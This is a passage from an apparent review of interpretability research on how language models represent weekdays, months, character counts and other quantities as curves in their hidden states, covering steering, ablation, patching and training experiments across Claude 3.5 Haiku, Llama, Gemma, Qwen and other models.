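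The steps could also come from the vocabulary, since English has seven names for days and none for the points between them. The sentence templates reduce this risk because day names held only 2% of the next-token probability at the full stop, compared with 74% at the answer position in the arithmetic questions. The researchers also excluded 14 weekday tokens from the output (each name with and without a leading space). The effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not day names, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the day names than random tokens' vectors were. Day names therefore amplify the pattern but do not fully explain it.

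### Clock times, uncertainty and web text

Natural inputs might still fall in the gaps if the angle depended on something besides the day. Gupta and colleagues first tested this with clock times, using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}". The first principal component mostly followed the hour, while the weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third. About 99.8% of the variation among the averages for each hour lay outside that plane.

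Within the plane, they reproduced the shifts that Engels and colleagues found: early times moved a day towards the previous day, and late times moved it towards the next. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring were a continuous scale of time, midnight would be halfway between two days, 22 to 30 degrees from each. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

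A steering experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers calculated the hour the model predicted after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's hidden state halfway to a neighbouring day changed that hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction that separates "late" from "early", with its component along the ring removed, moved the hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, and a change of this size can shift the predicted hour, but the time is not stored along the ring.

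The other possibility was that the arc between two days represents uncertainty, so that a hidden state for "Monday or Tuesday" might lie on it. The researchers wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days, and read the hidden state at the full stop at layer 28. As the preference became more even, the hidden states moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. When the preference tipped to the other day, most of them lay along that day's spoke. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt committed to one day. For pairs of days two apart, their typical distance from the nearest spoke barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.22 days.

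The pattern also held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty, such as percentages and odds. But for adjacent days, the two spokes were too close for the hidden states to separate cleanly, so the test is least informative about the gaps the spline fills in.

For the last test, Gupta and colleagues collected 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a day name, fitted the plane of the ring to a third of them, and projected the other 32,799 onto it. At first the gaps between days looked full, because hidden states for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their mean, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the typical distance from the mean to 0.23 radii and left seven clear clusters.

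This subtraction removes any shift that the context causes in all seven days at once. Such a shift doesn't represent an intermediate day, because it moves some days forwards around the ring and others backwards. If the context were setting a position in time, it should rotate the whole ring, and the subtraction would preserve that rotation. The researchers found no systematic rotation. So although the raw hidden states land between the means, their positions there don't seem to represent points between two days.

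### Why early and late steering differ

The smooth response at layer 28 and the staircase from layer 2 are compatible. Gupta and colleagues got both with Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions. Steering the day in the question at layer 2 produced the staircase, and steering the answer position at layer 28 produced the smooth response. At layer 28, few layers remain before the output, so a hidden state halfway between two days gives roughly a blend of the two days' probabilities. After layer 2, many more layers can move an intermediate hidden state towards the nearest day.

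A toy calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Let $p$ be a position between Monday at 0 and Tuesday at 1, and suppose each layer replaces it with

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and moves everything else towards the nearer end. A hidden state that starts at 0.25 moves to 0.16 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.01 after three. If we start at many positions, the response is a straight line when we read it immediately, but close to a step when we read it three layers later.

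Smooth steering at a late layer shows that the model can mix two answers, but not that it represents values between them. A test of whether it represents those values should change the hidden state early enough for the rest of the model to process the change.

### A quantity with values in between

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete, because there are only seven of them. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a continuous quantity, the centre of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from the distribution, and after about 100 numbers the model's predictions for the next one closely matched it. The centre can be 300, 350 or anything in between, so intermediate inputs are easy to produce.

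The averaged hidden states formed a smooth curve as the centre moved from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear probe for each centre and found that they could construct a probe for 350 from the probes for 300 and 400, without training. This is some evidence that the space between 300 and 400 is orderly, although a probe's weights don't necessarily point toward the hidden states.

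They also steered from a centre of 300 towards 700. Steering along a straight line made the predictions much too spread out by the time their centre reached 500, while steering along a fitted spline kept the spread closer to the intended 100. But they steered at the last layer, so this result has the same limitation as the smooth response for weekdays.

Even here, the hidden state does not always move along the curve. When the centre of the numbers in a list jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions soon centred on 700 but became much wider, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The hidden state passed through representations of wide distributions on the way.

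The researchers also tried to fill in a surface. They fitted one curve for changes in the centre and another for changes in the spread, then added the two changes to predict hidden states for other combinations of centre and spread. The predictions missed the real averages. For character counts, adding a curve for the count to one for the line width may therefore not give the hidden state for both.

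### Withholding a block of counts

Character counts differ from both cases because no line holds 42.5 characters, so no text can show whether the midpoint between the means for 42 and 43 has the right meaning. The hidden states of ordinary tokens probably land there anyway. In the web-text test, the spread within one day was about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring days. The probe that Gurnee and colleagues trained on character counts has a typical error of 5 characters, so the spread within one count may be around five times the distance between neighbouring counts. Finding hidden states between two neighbouring means is therefore no evidence of a continuous scale.

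The model could still have coarser discrete states, such as ten states spaced about 15 characters apart on average, one for each of the sparse features that cover the range. Averaging would hide the jumps between them, even if there were only two clusters, "early" and "late". A useful test has to span more characters than the noise does.

One test is to withhold the counts from 61 to 80 from both the PCA and the curve fit, then check whether their hidden states fall where the curve predicts. The earlier comparison between a helix and a spline withheld these counts only from the curve fit. The main alternative to a continuous curve is that the model switches between a state near the mean for 60 and another near the mean for 81. The average of any mixture of two clusters lies on the straight line between them, so if the withheld means bend away from that line, a simple switch cannot explain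 them.

How far they should bend depends on the curve. A circular component that turns once every 150 characters covers about 50 degrees between 60 and 81, and the midpoint of that arc is only 10% of the radius from the straight line. For a component that turns once every 75 characters, the distance is 36%. If slow components dominate, the researcher needs a longer block. A histogram of individual tokens can also help, but two equal clusters with a spread of 5 characters show separate peaks only if their centers are more than 10 characters apart.

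The researcher should test the model's behaviour separately. Gurnee and colleagues change the apparent count by subtracting the mean for the real count and adding the mean for another, as in the formula for steering weekdays. For a withheld count, the researcher would add the curve's prediction instead, and should do so in early layers, before the boundary heads compare the count with the line width.

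Suppose the lines are 80 characters wide. Counting the leading space, "aluminum" takes 9 characters and "tin" takes 4, so they fit after counts of up to 71 and 76 respectively. If positions in the withheld block stand for counts, the model should switch from predicting the word to predicting a line break about five characters later for "tin" than for "aluminum". If the model pulls every position towards one of two states, it should switch at about the same place for both words. Repeating the experiment with the measured means for counts 61 to 80 would show how sharp and accurate the switch can be without interpolation.

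## Testing whether the model uses the shape

A model can respond to a hidden state's position on a curve without using how the curve bends. Researchers who say that a model "uses" a curve of counts may mean that it needs the subspace containing the curve, that position within this subspace affects its output, or that its calculations depend on the curve's shape.

Claims about the subspace, the positions within it and the shape they form need separate tests. Deleting the subspace shows whether the model needs it. Moving a hidden state from one count's position in the subspace to another's shows whether that position affects the model's output. To test whether the model uses the shape, a researcher has to change the shape while keeping the counts distinguishable, or trace a calculation that would fail with any other shape.

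### Deleting the subspace

Gurnee and colleagues deleted the top principal components of the per-count means from Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden states at one early layer. If the columns of $P$ are $k$ of these components, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - PP^{\top}h$$

This deletion sets the coordinates on those $k$ axes to zero and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The researchers then measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that comes next. The deletion had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break.

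For comparison, the researchers deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. This is a fairly weak control, because a random subspace contains very little of any particular vector. Six random dimensions out of 4,096, for instance, hold on average 0.15% of a vector's squared length. Deleting almost any directions with a lot of variance would do more damage. The contrast between line breaks and other tokens is better evidence, since general damage would have raised the loss on other tokens too.

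Ablation also can't show that the subspace holds only the count. In superposition, other features may share the same dimensions, so deleting the subspace deletes part of them too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less of a risk here, because the count is active on nearly every token and would interfere with any feature that shared its dimensions.

Todd and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the top three components at layer 5 raised the average line-break error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect. Because zero may be far from any value the model normally produces, they also tried replacing the three coordinates with their averages, and got similar results.

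They also deleted a different three-dimensional subspace, which they had built from linear probes. One probe predicts the count, and the other two predict the cosine and sine of a wave with a period of 155 characters. Tokens follow a helix in these coordinates as well, but deleting this subspace raised the error noticeably only on lines longer than 150 characters. A clear helix can therefore appear in directions that the model mostly doesn't need.

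The probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one the means move along, which can explain this. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the means move along (1, 0) but the best probe's weights are (1, −1). Deleting the probe's direction leaves the means 71% as far apart as before, while deleting the direction of the means removes the count signal.

### Substituting one count for another

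To test whether position matters, Gurnee and colleagues changed the apparent count at the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42. They replaced the mean for 42 with the mean for another count $c$:

$$h' = h - m_{42} + m_c$$

Subtracting one mean and adding another preserves whatever else the hidden state contains, such as the identity of the word "called". Replacing the hidden state with $m_c$ would have erased that information.

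They made the change at three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, "also" and "called", because count features on both tokens feed into the prediction. To keep the two consistent, they set the count on "also" six characters lower than the count on "called". They then repeated the experiment using only the part of the change that lies in the top six components:

$$h' = h + PP^{\top}(m_c - m_{42})$$

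A lower count leaves room for "aluminum", so the model should become less likely to break the line. Changing these six coordinates was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is much stronger evidence than the ablation, which shows only that the model gets worse without the subspace. With substitution, a particular change in the subspace has the effect that a change in the count should have.

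The researchers repeated both tests on the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining. Deleting its subspace again had a large effect only before line breaks, and substituting a different number of characters remaining changed the probability of a break. (The model needs ten characters of room here instead of nine, because a full stop follows "aluminum".)

These substitutions don't test whether the model uses the curve's shape. Every substituted position comes from the model's own means, so it lies on the curve whatever the curve's shape. The experiment would work just as well if the model stored counts along a straight line.

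### Characters that mislead the count

Altering hidden states can produce vectors that no text would produce. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by altering the text instead. They looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of document. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but sometimes they attend to "@@", a delimiter in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting from the delimiter instead of from the line break.

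The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads then attended to the "@@" as well as to the line breaks, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, as the researchers had expected. It also affected prompts that explicitly asked the model to compare line lengths, where the model seemed to judge a line's length by the text after the "@@".

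To test whether any odd characters would have confused the model, the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. The original probability of a line break was 0.79. Most sequences changed it moderately and left a line break as the top prediction, but a few badly disrupted the prediction, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. The sequences that the counting heads attended to more also tended to affect the prediction more.

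This experiment supports the account of how the model counts, because the researchers used that account to choose characters that would disrupt the count. Code-like characters may also make a line break less likely for reasons unrelated to counting, so the evidence isn't conclusive. The experiment also provides little evidence about geometry, because a model that represented counts along a straight line would make the same error if its heads started counting from the wrong place.

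### How a patch can mislead

Patching can change a model's output in exactly the intended way without revealing how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. For an input $x$, its three hidden units hold

$$(x,\ 0,\ x)$$

and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the number.

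Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output only because it uses the difference between the two inputs in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second, which is normally dormant. So the output of 5 doesn't show that we have found where the network stores the number.

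Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given the text "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave some milk to", the model fills in "Mary". To do so, it tracks whether the repeated name (here "John") came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method for finding directions where patching has the desired effect on the output. They ran it on the hidden units of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and on the residual stream after that layer.

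The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. At 0% the gap is unchanged, and above 100% the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

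(In the residual stream, "later weights" means those of the three attention heads that matter most for this task.)

In the MLP, removing a component that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The search found an even more effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, the three results were similar, as one would expect if the direction carried the information.

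MLPs are especially prone to this problem. The one in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation space don't affect its output. The researchers found no direction in the residual stream that all later components ignore.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue mainly that hidden states naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ignored component. They also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a task like this, so one that closes half the gap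 is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test in the last row of the table would reject good directions. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the number. The part of it that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching 5 into 1 with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the output is 5 and the direction passes the test. The misleading direction passes too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that its output weights read. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

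The two sides agree on more than the reply's title suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and also found that it worked well in the residual stream (changing 70% of answers) and hardly at all in the MLP (4%). Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

This problem is less likely to affect the substitution experiments on character counts. They were done in the residual stream, and nobody searched for six components that would produce the right output. More importantly, the per-count means do not differ along a dormant direction, so swapping one mean for another does not change the activation along it. In the toy network, swapping in the mean for 5 adds (4, 0, 4) to the hidden state and leaves the dormant unit at 0.

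Keeping only six components could still separate two signals that normally cancel out. To guard against this, Gurnee and colleagues also substituted the whole mean. But the altered count still conflicts with the rest of the line, which the model can still read.

### Training a model towards a helix

Todd and colleagues tested the shape more directly by training Llama-3.1-8B to make its hidden states more like an ideal helix, to see whether this would make the model better at breaking lines. The model's means for each count already follow a helix-like path, but for individual tokens with counts from 20 to 150, an ideal helix has an R² of only 0.69, even in the coordinates of the three probes.

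The target for a count of $v$ was

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \frac{v}{155}\right)$$

after rotating and scaling the helix to match the original means. The training loss had two parts. One was the squared distance between each per-count mean and its target. The other encouraged the within-count spread to shrink to half its original size. Neither part depended on the text that the model predicted. The researchers trained only a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the model's existing weights, in the first six layers. For comparison, they trained an identical adapter in the ordinary way, to predict the next token.

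They trained both on lines of 20 to 150 characters and tested them on lines of up to 300. They measured error as how far the model's first predicted line break falls short of the width, after adding the length of the next word. Suppose the width is 80 and the model predicts a break after 60 characters, when the next word would have taken 9. With that word, the line would have been only 69 characters long, so the break is 11 characters too early.

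Training towards the helix cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, and ordinary training cut it to 4.6. When at least five earlier lines showed the width, the two trained models' average errors were within about 0.4 characters of each other. Much of the original model's error came from occasional line breaks that were 40 to over 100 characters too early.

It's impressive that training only the hidden states to fit a helix improved the output this much. But the improvement doesn't closely follow the quality of the fit. Helix training raised the R² of that fit from 0.69 to 0.93, while ordinary training raised it only to 0.73 yet produced the best line breaks. When the researchers included counts up to 300, the helix-trained model's R² fell to 0.34 because the hidden states do not make a second turn. Even so, both trained models improved most on long lines with few earlier examples.

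### Putting the improved helix back

The cleaner helix seems to explain little of the model's improvement. When Todd and colleagues replaced the original model's three probe coordinates with those of the helix-trained model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, about a tenth of the improvement from training. Patching in the coordinates from the ordinarily trained model gave the same result.

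They also tried patching the directions in which the original and helix-trained hidden states differed most. At layer 5, patching the top 16 directions increased the error (16.1 characters), and it took 1,024 directions to recover 68% of the improvement. Sixty-four directions were enough to recover about as much in layers 14 to 20. Training had therefore changed much more than the three coordinates it was supposed to change.

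This doesn't prove that the shape is irrelevant. The original model already didn't need the three probe coordinates on lines of up to 150 characters, so improving them may have had little effect because later layers barely used them. The count may also be stored in other directions, where training can improve it too by changing the weights that compute it.

### Rival targets

Training towards a different target is a better test of the shape. Todd and colleagues report several such alternatives in an appendix, all using the same adapter and training text.

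| Target | Where they applied it | Error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | Three probes | 7.3 |
| The count itself | Count probe | 7.9 |
| Circle | Two wave probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | Count probe | 8.4 |
| The model's original means, moved further apart | Three probes | 9.0 |
| The model's original means, moved further apart | Top three principal components | 9.6 |
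| Ideal helix | Random three dimensions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | Top three principal components | 13.2 |

Training a single probe to output the right number gives 90% of the helix's improvement without specifying any curve. The helix's lead of 0.6 characters is larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.1 for both methods. But the researchers tuned the radius and spread for the helix, then used the same settings for the circle, the line and the original means in the probe coordinates, which favors the helix.

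The helix target in random dimensions still gave almost half of the improvement, even though there was no reason to expect the original model to keep a helix there. A likely explanation is that the early layers must compute an accurate count before they can put it anywhere, and later layers can then use that count through other directions.

The last row fits worst with the idea that an ideal helix would work best for the model. The ablation showed that the model relies on the top three principal components, but making the means a perfect helix there hardly helped. Moving the model's own means further apart in the same subspace worked much better, and a larger scale reduced the error to 7.8. Perhaps later layers depend on the proportions of the existing curve, which an ideal helix would distort.

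As a side effect, helix training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary training lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points and left the GSM8K score unchanged. The directions that helix training adjusted may have held other useful features, as superposition would predict.

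These experiments support the claim that a more accurate internal count leads to better line breaks, but they provide little evidence for the helix in particular. The best evidence that a model uses the bends in a count curve still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku's boundary heads, whose weights slide the count curve along the width curve.

### The months circle and decimal addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by adding numbers. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Language models arrange the months in a circle, so the model could instead have rotated half a turn from August to February.

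They first used distributed alignment search on the residual stream at the last token to find where the model does the calculation. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months to add by patching a small subspace, and over 95% of the time the model gave the answer that the change implied. Just after that MLP, patching the starting month no longer worked reliably, but patching the answer did. The same layer also computed the answer for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

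If the model were rotating around the circle of months, the circle should be present at the last token, where the addition takes place. The researchers found the circle at the token for the starting month in every part of the model, but at the last token they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25.

Patching between tasks gave stronger evidence. Patching the relevant subspace of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". It did this about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model write 14. This worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never made the model write a month.

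The patches distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15. A circle of months could not produce this result, because both sums would be at the same point, March. In 63% of the cases where the model gave the wrong month, patching showed that it had computed the right sum, so some of its mistakes must come from converting the sum to a month.

The researchers also trained probes on ordinary addition, using waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and used them to steer the answers to questions about months. Setting the waves to a different sum changed the answer to the corresponding month. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which suggests the model also gets information about the sum from elsewhere.

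Finally, they identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that write the sum. Each responds periodically, with a period suited to decimal numbers rather than a period of 12. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

These findings are compatible with the earlier experiment in which moving Monday's hidden state around the weekday circle changed the model's answer. The model can use the angle to identify the day in the question and then convert that day to a number, so the angle can affect the answer even though the model does not do its arithmetic by moving around the circle.

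### When the right circles help

Todd and colleagues used this account of month arithmetic to choose a second training target. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for months up to 95 months ahead, it answered correctly 36.3% of the time. They trained it to place the starting month and the number of months to add on ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, close to the best result from ordinary training, 71.9%.

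Here the shape made more difference than it did for character counts. Training towards evenly spaced points on a line gave 60.5%, training probes to output the two numbers gave 45.9%, and moving the model's own means further apart on the same planes gave 61.9%. Applying the ideal circles to random planes made the model worse than before, at 28.4%. The decimal circles were also better supported, because Feucht and colleagues had already linked them to a calculation inside the model, whereas a helix that turns once per line would fit almost any smooth path.

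But patching the improved circles into the original model again barely raised accuracy, to 37.3%. Patching the 16 directions in which the original and circle-trained models differed most raised it to 68.9%. These directions mainly carry the sum. When the researchers replaced each prompt's values in those directions with the average for all prompts with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%. Training on the two inputs had led the model to compute a better sum and store it outside the planes the researchers were adjusting.

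It is still unclear what the circle of months is for. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that count forwards. They did not trace how the model turns 14 into February. The circle appears at the last token a few layers after the addition, so the model may use it for that conversion.

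## Repeating the analysis on other models and other quantities

Most of the detailed evidence about count curves comes from one quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. Other researchers have looked for similar curves in open models and with other quantities. Their results match the Haiku results in some comparisons but not in others.

### What would count as the same result

Another model behaves similarly if it also breaks lines in the right places. A model that doesn't may have no count to look for. Even with similar behaviour, though, a model could be using a different method to place the breaks.

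A similar pattern of inner products is more specific evidence than a similar-looking projection. Even if two models have hidden states of different sizes, we can compare their similarity matrices entry by entry without choosing a projection. Any smooth path produces a bright diagonal, so we should expect the matrices to agree there. Finding the outer positive bands of ringing in both, or a diagonal that widens towards high counts, would be more informative.

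A similar mechanism would mean that the model follows the same steps to compute and use the count. In line breaking, the most distinctive step is when attention heads align the count curve with the line-width curve at a small offset.

A similar-looking plot is the weakest evidence that two results match, because a random walk plotted with PCA also looks like one turn of a helix. Plots are also the easiest result to produce.

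### Line breaking in seven open models

In the T-Tech replication, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky tested models from five families on text wrapped at 150 characters. The last column of the table shows how steadily the per-count means circle the origin in the plane of PC1 and PC2, measured as the share of steps from one count to the next that turn in the overall direction of rotation.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Probe R² | Variance of means in PCs 1–3 | Steps turning the same way |
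|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.791 | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 95.4% | – |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 0.491 | 98.2% | – |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 0.363 | 78.8% | 57.7% |

(The line-break score covers only the places where a break belongs, so a model that predicted a break after every word would score 100%.)

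Most of these models can do the task, but their size doesn't determine which ones can. The largest GPT-2 predicts 19.7% of line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicts 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more, particularly how much formatted text they contain.

A model that ranks high in one column can rank low in another. The two Pythia models have similar probe scores, but one predicts far more line breaks. Gemma-3-4B has the highest share of variance in three components but the second-worst probe. That is possible because the share of variance describes only the means. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.868 corresponds to a typical error of 16 characters, and an R² of 0.491 to a typical error of 31.

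T-Tech reports two differences from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The count is easiest to read in layer 3 or later, whereas in Haiku a linear probe already reaches 0.985 after layer 1. The helix is also cleanest in PCs 1 to 3, with less regular structure in PCs 4 to 6. The open models may have a coarser count, which needs fewer bends. The text also differed, since Gurnee and colleagues mixed 28 line widths, and the changing mix of widths can add components. Running the open models on the same mixture would help separate these explanations.

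T-Tech also reports that the curve turns counterclockwise in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but clockwise in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. This is not a real difference between the models, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping PC2 reverses the direction.

The steady turning is also weak evidence. T-Tech fitted a straight line to the angle in Llama-3.1-8B and got an R² of 0.983 and one turn every 155 characters. The same calculation on the formula for an idealised random walk of 150 steps gives an R² of about 0.98 and one turn every 184 steps, with every step turning in the same direction.

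The sparse features are better evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, the 20 features that vary most with the count peak at places spread over almost the whole line. Many respond to one stretch of counts, as in Haiku. One Llama feature peaks near 62 characters, for example. (Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed that they track position.)

T-Tech also projected the means onto the space spanned by selected features. In Llama and Gemma, the projected curve nearly overlapped the original in the first five components. This test is more lenient than the one Gurnee and colleagues ran on Haiku, because a projection can scale each feature direction by any amount, while they used only the features' actual activations.

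The replication therefore provides evidence of similar behaviour, an ordered curve and a similar tiling by features. T-Tech did not examine attention heads or change any hidden states. Todd and colleagues later improved line breaking in Llama-3.1-8B by training its hidden states towards an ideal helix.

### Counting down in Llama-3.1-70B

Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar mechanism in a task without line breaks. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence that had a given number of words and ended with a given word, such as "telescope". The model almost always got the length exactly right for targets below 11 words.

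To find where the model stores the target length, they paired prompts that differed only in that length. They cut off the longer sentence at the point where the shorter one would have ended. They then replaced the hidden state of the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, with the one from the prompt with the shorter target. Doing this between about layers 4 and 18 made the final word much more likely. After layer 18 it had almost no effect, so the length must have reached later tokens by then.

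Only three attention heads in layer 18 carried a noticeable amount from that token to the sentence. One was most active early in the sentence, another began to respond in the middle, and the third peaked at the end. Their combined output was largest just before the target length, whatever that length was.

The model can also infer an unstated length from examples. Dunefsky and colleagues showed it two random strings of equal length, each enclosed in backticks, and had it predict where a third would end. They then replaced the hidden states on the closing backticks of strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters with those from strings of 10 to 24. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. The closing backtick thus stores the length of the string before it, just as the line-break token in Haiku stores the width of the line before it.

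The geometry also matches. The heads' keys, from the closing backticks, lie on a curve ordered by length, and their queries, from the current string, lie on a similar curve ordered by position. In two of the heads, a query is most similar to the key for the length the string has just reached. In the head that responds earliest, it is most similar to the key for a longer length. This architecture uses one set of keys for every eight heads, and all three heads share the same set, so the different offsets must come from the queries. The similarities between keys and queries also show ringing.

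This matches Haiku more closely than any of the line-breaking plots do. It includes the alignment between two curves, a computation split among heads (in Haiku, boundary heads usually come in sets of about three) and changes to hidden states that alter the model's behaviour. It is not fully independent, because Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both studies and knew what pattern to look for.

The heads seem to use one scale for several kinds of length. Dunefsky and colleagues compared keys from requests for a number of words, from random strings and from DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind with the most similar key. The matched lengths lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, as if the model converted between words and characters at a fixed rate.

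To find other uses, they took the average output of layer 18's attention at a given distance from the end of a sentence and subtracted the average elsewhere. They then searched ordinary text and chat logs for tokens with a similar output. Matches appeared in haiku and near the ends of cryptographic hashes, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. They picked these examples by hand, so the list shows how varied the matches are but not how common. A match also doesn't prove that the model relied on the three heads at that token.

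### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Bassi and Tomar applied the method to five other quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: bracket depth, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of numbers in web text. They measured number size by power of ten, so numbers from 10 to 99 count as 1 and numbers from 100 to 999 count as 2.

| Quantity | Values | PCs needed for 90% of variance | Best probe score on new tokens | Largest twist score in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B |
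|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% | 0.03, 0.06, 0.13 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% | – |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% | 0.21, 0.33, 0.80 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% | 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 |
| Number size | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.72 |

The twist score measures how much an attention head rearranges the means. Let $d$ be the list of distances between all pairs of means, and $d_Q$ the same list after multiplying the means by the head's query matrix $W_Q$. Then

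$$\text{twist} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(d,\ d_Q)$$

An order score accompanies the twist measure. It is the absolute rank correlation between the values and their positions along PC1 after the multiplication. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that twist indentation most have order scores of at least 0.77, while those that twist number size most score no higher than 0.23. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the indentation heads transform an ordered curve in a useful way, as in Haiku, and that the number heads only scramble the means.

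However, the twist score does not measure what Gurnee and colleagues call twisting. A boundary head slides the count curve along the line-width curve. A pure rotation can do this without changing any distance within the count curve, so the twist score would be 0. To detect a boundary head, we have to compare queries with keys, as Dunefsky and colleagues did.

The order score has limits as well. Indentation has only six levels, and a random order of six items scores 0.77 or more about 10% of the time. Values in perfect order around a circle can score 0, because their PC1 coordinates rise and then fall.

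In Qwen3-4B, PC1's share of the variance for indentation and table rows jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers. Bassi and Tomar describe this as a collapse to a one-dimensional manifold, but one extreme mean could produce the same jump. The first token of a text often has an unusual hidden state and would usually fall at indentation 0 or row 0, so it could pull the mean for that value far from the others. Leaving out first tokens would test this.

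### Bracket depth as a curve or an outlier

For bracket depth, PC1 explains more than 90% of the variance of the means in the middle and later layers of all three models. Bassi and Tomar call this a one-dimensional manifold and say it replicates the curve in Haiku. Their similarity matrix for Gemma-2-2B suggests something simpler, because depth 0 points in its own direction while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical.

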